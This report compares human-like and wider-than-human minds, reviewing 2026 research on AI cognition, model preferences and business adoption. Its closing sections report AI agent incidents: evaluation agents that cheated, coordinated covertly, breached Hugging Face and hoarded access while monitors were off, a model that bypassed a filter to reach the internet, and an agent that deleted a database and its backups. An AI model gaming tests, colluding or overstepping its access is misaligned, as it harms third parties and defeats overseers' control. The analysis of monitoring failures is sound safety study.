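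Shulman and Bostrom saw one way to speed this up. If scientists could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in the laboratory, selecting each time, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Biologists have produced live mice from eggs made this way, but no human children. Even if it worked in people, the final embryo would need about twenty years to become an adult.

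Neurons in a dish grow faster than people, but they have much the same limits. One of Kagan and colleagues' methods took about eighty days to turn human stem cells into a culture ready to play Pong. The culture's play cannot be sped up, and when the culture dies, its replacement has to learn from the beginning. Researchers are looking for ways to copy what neurons have learned, as engineers already do with software. The full title of *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) refers to a "knowledge transplant", but even a reliable way to pass a trained response between small cultures would be a long way from copying a mind.

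A company with enough computers could deploy a million copies of a new machine mind within months, whereas a million people with the same abilities would require a million pregnancies and two decades of childhood. This difference is strong evidence against the claim that biological and mechanical minds would cause equally large and equally fast disruption. The first brain emulation might take many decades to produce, but after that emulations would spread as fast as any other software.

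The weak reading, that either kind of mind could be disruptive, is easier to defend. No experiment has found a law of biology that confines living brains to the human range, and the rat and monkey experiments suggest that none exists for perception. A change can also be disruptive because of its size, not only its speed. If wealthy families selected embryos for five generations and others did not, the result might resemble Hibbard's society of unequal minds, and a century's warning would help only if somebody acted on it. This remains speculation, because no such people exist.

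Enhancing adults complicates the comparison because it doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up. The rats needed a month to learn to use infrared, and surgeons could in principle give many adults the same implant within a few years. The implants would be made in factories, and engineers could improve them every year, as with other electronics. The quickest way to widen a biological mind may therefore be to add a machine to it, but a mind widened that way would be a poor test of what living tissue can do alone.

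## Experiments on whether today's AI is human-like or wider than human

Some of today's AI systems learn from human writing, and others take in information that people cannot use. If human-like minds integrate into society and wider ones disrupt it, it matters whether the AI of 2026 is human-like or wider.

Neither "human-like" nor "wider than human" describes today's AI well. General-purpose language models mostly take in the kinds of information that people do and express human goals, but their mix of strengths and errors is unlike any person's. The systems that go furthest beyond the human range, such as those that read genomes, do one kind of work and serve goals that people choose.

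### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may far surpass people at one task and fail at another that any adult finds easy. Even within a single task, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, but it still has to find food and a mate, and AI doesn't need to do either.

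Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common picture in which narrow AI broadens into human-level AGI and then rises to superintelligence. Like Kevin Kelly, they deny that there is a single scale of intelligence. Building one would require listing every kind of task, deciding how much each counts, and combining the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable scheme might give it a very different number. Leike and Hutter found much the same problem in the mathematics of the Legg–Hutter score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to gain a broad range of abilities without those abilities ever being humanlike overall.

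If they are right, AI engineers may never build a machine that belongs in the table's human-like cell, because their systems will be better than people at some things and worse at others.

In early 2026 four researchers, including the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that they looked for increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation to expert work to revolutionary discoveries, and thought the best models had reached the expert level. But they called this intelligence "alien", so they disagree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel less than it first seems.

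In a reply to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. He argued that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they produce their answers in much the way we do. A system's mistakes and its choices between equally acceptable options reveal more about how it works than its correct answers do, so psychologists have begun to compare these with people's.

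### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) gathered data for *Centaur* from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each participant's next choice. *Nature* published the work in August 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

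The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made. Psychologists' specialised models, each designed for one kind of experiment, assigned about 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned about 56%. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that had offered two. After the training, the model's internal activity better predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, although it had not been trained on any brain scans.

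Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines, and the better one becomes the worse one halfway through. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns, because people usually stick with a machine for a while. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game using its own choices. In some runs it never changed machines after the reversal, and on the whole it adapted less well than the untrained Llama. It also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test with changing rules.

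Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind and found humanlike exploration in a game where Namazova and colleagues did not. The disagreement is unresolved, but it shows that the result depends on details of the test.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur follows instructions. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that understood the order would have stopped predicting people's answers. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks, probably because people's answers contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that a model can exploit without knowing the task. Centaur did better with the real instructions, so it was not ignoring the text completely.

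The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested Centaur on abilities that have clear human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. For example, Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven.

In the terms Zanichelli and colleagues use for brain models, Centaur is a simulation and far from an emulation. The gap between predicting and acting also matters for claim A, that a human-like mind on a new substrate would integrate. A newcomer to a society has to live with the results of her own decisions for years, and Centaur is least like a person in that situation.

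### Comparisons across many models

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. Many questions had no correct answer, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to an accident. The researchers measured how closely each model's average answers matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They then split the human participants into two groups and compared the groups in the same way, to estimate the best match a model could be expected to reach.

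| Material in the experiment | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models were more humanlike, but they improved much more slowly in this respect than in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems with checkable answers, whereas nobody can automatically check a judgment about blame. The newest model they tested came out in April 2026, so later ones may have closed some of the gap.

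A model could also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this in the 11 experiments that reported accuracy. People averaged 79% on these and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini's answers were also closest to people's in the experiments where it did best relative to them. Poor data is also an unlikely explanation, because when 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original participants' more closely than Gemini's did.

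Other researchers have studied how people and models group things. In an *odd-one-out* task, the participant sees three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a teapot, and picks the one that fits least well. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people's choices with those of two early models from OpenAI and Google. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analysed 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. For people and for each model, 66 features were enough to describe the choices. Many of the models' features, such as whether something is an animal or has a fine pattern, were easy to interpret and corresponded well to the human ones.

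This is good evidence that training on human material gives a model something like human concepts. Such training works less well for concepts that depend on having a body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words, and the ratings diverged for qualities that people learn by sensing and moving. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text came closer to people in Du's study, so wider training may partly fix this.

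Developers can also train models directly to be more humanlike. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes image models that learned to make humanlike odd-one-out choices. In one set of comparisons, the models agreed with the majority of people 66% to 69% of the time, while the score for agreement among people was 62%. A model can beat that score by learning the majority's choices, which few individuals share on every question.

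Comparing mistakes is a stricter test than comparing scores, because two students who both score 80% in an exam may fail different questions, which would suggest that they had learned different things. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the answers of 45 vision models and ten people on solid black silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 made errors on the same silhouettes as people about as consistently as one person does with another. Of those four, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to people. A highly accurate model can therefore make human-like errors, at least on this narrow task. However, models that grouped shapes as people do often grouped colours or objects differently, so similarity to people in one task was a poor guide to similarity in another.

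### Likeness in the eye of the reader

*Asymmetric Communication* objects on philosophical grounds to drawing any conclusion about minds from results like these. The person who reads a model's answer decides what it means, whether it is right and what to do about it, and people are responsible for any harm it causes. On this view, the likeness that a user notices in conversation comes from the user's own habits of interpretation, and a more capable model only makes it more tempting to attribute that likeness to the model.

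*Asymmetric Communication* disputes the inference that a model is a member of a community because its answers are similar to people's. In its account, a member must be able to make a commitment that others can challenge and enforce. The paper calls this a matter of position, so no amount of humanlike behaviour could be enough. The objection does not affect the measurements themselves, because calculating that a model's ratings match people's at 0.59 rather than 0.93 does not require anyone to interpret a conversation.

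This makes the objection impossible to test in a laboratory, but also less damaging to claim A than it appears. People give one another positions through law and custom. A company has no body or childhood, yet it can make a contract and lose a lawsuit. *Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a comparable standing, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal for private-law rights is one way to try. If it succeeded, an AI system could become a party to agreements without closely resembling a person.

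### Reading what experts cannot

The evidence is quite different for information types. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Eye specialists look for disease in such photographs but had not known that the photographs could reveal a patient's sex. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the model could tell which was which about 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages to within about three years on average.

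Telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph may not be outside the human range, because people can look at the photograph too. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured visible features of the photographs, such as the paths of the arteries, and found that a combination of them separated men from women much better than chance. People may have been able to see the difference but not known which features to look at.

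DNA is a better example, because a person can read the letters A, C, G and T but cannot tell from them whether a mutation is dangerous. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo 2, a model trained only to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, using 9.3 trillion letters from across the living world. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sequence with and without it. A large drop in probability suggests that the mutation is harmful, because evolution has probably tended to eliminate changes like it. With this method, and no training on patients' records, Evo 2 was good at separating harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene that affects the risk of breast cancer.

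AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes in up to a million letters of DNA at once and predicts how a change would affect the activity of nearby genes (Žiga Avsec and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It matched or outperformed the best rival programs in nearly all of 26 tests. Other models design new proteins and genomes. Thomas Hayes and colleagues used a model called ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025). Later that year, researchers in California used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

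### Why institutions absorbed these tools

None of these systems has caused anything like disruption. One reason is that they give their results in terms that institutions already use. Doctors were already sorting mutations into harmful and harmless, and laboratories already treated computer predictions as one piece of evidence among several, so a hospital could adopt a better predictor without changing its rules.

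Regulators also had a suitable procedure. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation. The agency relied on a trial of 900 patients that allowed it to compare the program's results with those of human experts.

Physical work slows the rest down. A model can propose a protein in seconds, but someone must then make and test it, and a medicine needs years of trials. The systems also have no goals that their discoveries would serve. A genome model that finds a dangerous mutation has no goal of curing anyone or avoiding being switched off, so the theory of instrumental convergence does not predict that it will seek power.

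Restraint by developers has also helped. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model harder to misuse. A model that can help design a virus that infects bacteria could be dangerous if used by someone who wanted to design one that infects people. The disruption would then come from combining a wide range of information with a hostile human goal.

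Society may also seem to absorb an AI smoothly because nobody has noticed a problem. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The models succeeded even after the researchers degraded the images until they looked like plain grey squares. A hospital's diagnostic program could therefore treat racial groups differently, and a doctor looking at the same scans would not see how. The audits of AI systems that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would still work here, but only if someone compared the results by race.

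These tools show that a new information type does not cause upheaval by itself. They do not refute claim B, that a wider-than-human mind would disrupt society, because that claim concerns general intelligences. But the boundary between such tools and general intelligences is becoming less clear. In 2025 researchers from Google and Yale trained a general language model to read gene activity in single cells, representing each cell as a "sentence" that listed its genes from most to least active. The model predicted that a certain drug would make some tumour cells more visible to the immune system under particular conditions, and experiments on human cells supported the prediction. A language model can also send a DNA sequence to a specialised genome model and use the answer. A biologist can do the same, and the definition of the human range excludes such help. The same rule could fairly apply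 to the language model, but engineers can join two programs far more closely than anyone can join a biologist to her computer.

### Preferences of language models

A wider-than-human mind must also have goals that people could not understand or pursue. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for goals by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a stranger's life, and checking whether the choices were consistent. Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, for example, is inconsistent because the preferences form a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the preferences checked formed a cycle.

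The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. OpenAI presumably did not intend this. But valuing one nation's people above another's is a familiar human failing, so the result suggests bad goals but not incomprehensible ones.

Stated preferences are also easy to change. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that minor changes to a question's format could shift the cultural values a model expressed. Mazeika's questions had only two possible answers and no option to call two lives equal, so a small bias could look like a firm conviction.

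A model's actions may be better evidence of its preferences than its answers. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung first asked several of Anthropic's Claude models which topics they preferred. They then let each model move around a virtual environment where different places offered different topics, and in some versions they attached costs or rewards to the choices. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more so for some models than others. However, when the researchers reworded questions about well-being without changing their meaning, the models' answers changed. A person whose answers changed in this way would seem to have no settled view of their own well-being.

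All these experiments share a limitation that matters for claim B. The researchers wrote the options, so every goal they could detect was one that a human had already thought of and put into words. An experiment of this kind could find that a model cared about money or poetry, but would probably miss a preference for some pattern in data that has no human name. The evidence that current models have human goals is therefore partly a result of the questions. Training on human writing still makes human goals the most likely kind. (What AI agents have done when nobody was running an experiment is a separate source of evidence.)

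### Conventions among groups of models

Integration requires newcomers to pick up customs. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language models would form customs. They created groups of at least 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired the copies at random. Each copy chose a letter as a "name", and both gained points if their letters matched. Each copy had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

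After several rounds, nearly the whole group was using the same letter, though nobody had told it which to choose. Some letters won more often than others even when a single copy had shown no initial preference for them, so the bias arose from the interaction between copies. When the researchers added a few copies that always used a different letter, a large enough minority could get the rest of the group to switch. Experiments with people have produced similar results.

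Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the game is well known in social science. They found that the models could recognise its structure and recall its usual outcome, which would mean the convention came from their training data. *Asymmetric Communication* objects to the word "convention", arguing that a stable pattern among machines becomes a norm only when people treat it as one.

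Even without these objections, the result would be mixed evidence for claim A. The ability to settle on a shared custom helps a newcomer fit in, but these groups developed their customs without any human members. A million copies that dealt mostly with one another might likewise form habits without their human neighbours. Agreeing on a letter also requires no sacrifice, whereas the customs that hold a society together often require people to give something up, such as their place in a queue.

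### Uneven scores

Current test scores show how strange the most capable models are. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when an earlier version of the set appeared in July 2025. Very few mathematicians could solve even one of these problems outside their own speciality.

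ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many moves this takes. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. A person who could do research in several branches of mathematics but lost to ordinary players at a simple new game would be very unusual.

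The gap is closing quickly, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was about 0.5%. It also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Much of its weakness therefore seems to have been in keeping track of what had already happened. People can make up for a poor memory by taking notes, but few of them improve from mediocre to nearly perfect within a day. A survey of what AI cannot do may become outdated when only the surrounding software changes.

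Neither test measures whether a mind is wider than human, since people wrote all the mathematics problems and can win all the games.

### What tests of single abilities leave out

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we should not judge a system's general intelligence by a single test. A ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system is stupid, just as falling for optical illusions does not prove that people are, and a high IQ score does not prove that a system can cope with the world.

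We can infer more from a person's test result than the test directly measures, because human abilities and motives tend to come together. A driving examiner checks a teenager's steering and her knowledge of road signs. The examiner does not check whether she knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, or whether she wants to avoid prison, because almost everyone who passes does. We cannot assume the same of a strange intelligence, which could pass the same test and lack any of the other abilities and motives that make the test a sensible basis for letting someone drive.

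Most of the experiments are also too short. CogGym does not yet include repeated games or situations in which several participants respond to one another, although much of social life consists of these. It takes many encounters to learn whether someone keeps a promise when they would gain by breaking it, or treats a neighbour fairly after a quarrel. Researchers also usually test a model as an individual, while a society would deal with a very large number of copies.

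Human communities deal with this uncertainty about newcomers by waiting. An immigrant to the United States usually must be a permanent resident for five years before applying for citizenship, and officials then consider her conduct as well as her English and civics test. AI companies tend to replace their leading models within a year, and the successor may have different strengths and preferences. No model has yet been used unchanged for long enough to build a comparable record.

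## Observation of AI systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Individual AI models don't stay in use for long, but people have been using some version of AI for several years. Surveys measure how many firms use it and what they gain from it. Since the summer of 2026, detailed accounts have also described *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, breaking into computers that nobody had asked them to access.

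The surveys mostly describe integration, with AI spreading gradually under existing laws and customs. The break-ins look more like early signs of disruption, though companies and governments have contained the damage so far. Intelligence wider than the human range seems to have played little part in either.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about their use of AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of firms used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to early May, so much of the growth came after that. At the average pace from November 2025 to October 2026, half of all firms would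 be using AI in about three more years.

We can't extend this series back before November 2025. As the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the earlier question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", while the new one covers any business function. A chart joining the two would show a sudden jump, largely because of the change in wording.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Census figure is lower partly because it counts a shop with two employees the same as a company with ten thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Willison (2026)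 reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the average for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% by October 2026.

Workers may also use AI before their employers have decided anything about it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that said they had adopted AI.

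However, a person or business can count as using AI while using it very little. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

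### Output, earnings and the time it takes to check

Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment slightly. These figures are all opinions, and an executive who uses AI for an hour and a half a week may not notice its effects elsewhere in the company. Even if the true effects were several times larger, they would be far smaller than those in Hanson's growth model, where output doubles every 18 months.

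A 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between use and results. According to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of all respondents said AI had raised earnings, a share that has hardly changed.

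Software is a good place to look for larger effects, because language models write code well and code doesn't have to be manufactured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same team, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, but some of it probably waited for a person to read it or never reached a customer.

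*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes human checking as a bottleneck. It says that the first AI products to succeed were those whose output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Fullstory reports that 80% of "digital experience professionals" now spend more time reviewing AI's work, though it sells software and has a commercial interest in the subject.

The surveys fit the "normal technology" view for now, but they can't show whether AI is changing firms slowly because organisations always adapt slowly, or because managers don't yet trust it to work alone and so check its work. If checking is the cause, the gradual pace will last only until firms stop checking, and change could then speed up quickly.

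### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of harm to workers is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

Part of this gap between groups could have other causes. Most jobs that AI can do are desk jobs, and people can do many of those from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms that moved to remote work may have cut junior hiring with or without AI. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reported that remote work did not explain the whole decline. Researchers also disagree about the evidence, since Wu reached a contrary finding for graduates. There is no similar economy without AI, so researchers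 can only compare occupations with one another. The exposed occupations also differ from the others in how much they hired after the pandemic and how sensitive they are to interest rates.

If AI is responsible, the reason is that it does the same work more cheaply, not its range. Junior programmers and customer-service staff work with text, speech and code, which are all human information types. The effect on wages is like the emulated clerk's, but smaller, and the software causing it doesn't emulate a person. As in Borjas's disputed finding about Miami, the workers who may have lost out are those whose work is most like what the software does.

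A 19% gap for one age group in some occupations is not disruption in the sense used here. Unemployment insurance, retraining and career changes can absorb it, although it is still hard on a 23-year-old who has just finished a programming degree. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a later shortage of people experienced enough to check AI's work, which may be the larger risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

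In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and set tens of thousands of agents to work on separate tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets.

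The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents had gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers, but the company said they had reached only five customer datasets.

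The agents were trying to pass the test. Many of their tasks had no solution, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calculates that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had an answer, but they had cheated to get it and believed the scoring program would detect this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

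Cheating in an exam and hiding the evidence is familiar human behaviour, and the agents also treated one another in familiar ways. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group and they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to harm a real company, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

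OpenAI also found the instrumental power-seeking that Cotra described. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group later. But their goals didn't extend beyond the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

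The number of agents mattered more than the ability of any one agent. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have matched several of the group's achievements, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others, and new agents could start from everything the group had posted. This resembles Henrich's account of human culture, except that the agents accumulated their knowledge in days rather than generations.

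Supervision was also poor. OpenAI has monitors that check agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the warning didn't lead to an adequate response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signals.

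OpenAI later gave models the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, and their tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. The models' range was the same in both conditions, so a difference in range does not explain the drop. An outside team should repeat the measurement because OpenAI made it and has an interest in the result, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

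A skilled team of human hackers could probably have done the same with the same access, since criminals regularly break into companies that are better defended than most. But it would be hard to recruit 700 hackers in a few days, and each additional recruit might warn the victim or tell the police. Human conspirators do have the advantage that nobody can read their thoughts, whereas the agents wrote out much of their reasoning, which OpenAI could have used to catch them.

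We know more about this incident than about any other, but the account has weaknesses. Cotra and Wijk work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment for the investigation, but they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on data that OpenAI supplied. There was so much data that they had to analyse it with AI, and they chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

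### Smaller incidents

Other agents exceeded their limits with less effect. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe agents that probed many official sites, apparently in search of public data. They found two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed, and no case in their records where an agent obtained private information. Anthropic then reported that its own agents had interfered with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026). California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's models went further and obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

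The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment in which AI agents went outside their permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, a Serbian news report. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade volunteers on a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute stopped the test and found no harm to real users. Its staff had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

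Supervision partly worked in an incident at OpenAI on 20 September. A model in training had to identify an acquaintance a blogger had mentioned, and it got around a faulty filter to consult a chatbot on the internet. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The model asked for more information and never identified the acquaintance.

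Ordinary businesses have had accidents too. In May 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, a software company, ran into a problem with login details during a routine task and deleted the company's main database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had general permission to delete things without asking anyone. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports this explanation and cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That figure combines minor disruptions with serious losses, and it doesn't show how many similar accidents the same firms' employees caused.

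Kurir also reports that hackers linked to Kazakhstan used an AI agent to help steal more than 2,000 documents from government institutions in Tajikistan. In this case the agent did what its users wanted and saved them work at several stages.

### What caused each case

The table sorts the cases by their most likely causes. The first row assumes that AI is in fact behind the employment gap.

| Case | Most likely causes | Could people with the same access have done it? |
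|---|---|---|
| Fewer young workers in exposed jobs | Cheap copies that do routine work | Yes. Cheaper staff abroad could have a similar effect |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The aim of passing a test at any cost, large numbers, missing supervision | Yes, but 700 people would be hard to recruit and keep quiet |
| Probing of government websites | Persistence in looking for data, weak limits | Yes |
| Internet access on 20 September | A faulty filter, slow shutdown | Yes, easily |
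| Deleted database at PocketOS | Too much permission, no confirmation step | Yes. One careless employee would be enough |
| Theft of Tajik documents | The hackers' own motives, with AI saving them time | Yes, more slowly |

None of these agents needed a type of information that people can't use, and none is known to have pursued a goal that people couldn't understand. Poor supervision contributed to most of the incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* goes further and finds monitoring and controls lacking in all the documented cases. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's monitors detected the September incident quickly, and the failure was in acting on that detection to stop it.

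The effect of speed is harder to assess. The PocketOS agent could delete a database before anyone objected, but a person could do the same by typing one wrong command. At Hugging Face, speed mattered in combination with the number of agents, because hundreds of them joined the attack within hours of seeing the others' messages. A manager who checked on the test once a day would have missed the moment when the agents went from cheating to attacking another company.

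This evidence counts against the idea that a wide range is necessary for trouble. It is much weaker evidence about whether a wide range would be sufficient. The models behind these agents are neither human-like minds nor fully general intelligences that exceed the human range, so they provide only an indirect test of claims A and B. Reporting is also biased, because investigators know how to look for stolen data and broken rules but would probably miss harm done through patterns that nobody can perceive.

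### Pauses and official responses

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the attack in August by announcing a pause in some training of its latest models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company paused again after the incident of 20 September because its first round of improvements had proved insufficient. The second pause lasted 11 days. Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

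The 11-day pause was short, but it shows that a company can stop work on its most valuable product when something goes wrong. Jedlička finds that predictions of gradual human decline leave out this kind of corrective reaction. The reaction has to stay useful, however, and OpenAI has admitted that future models may find other gaps.

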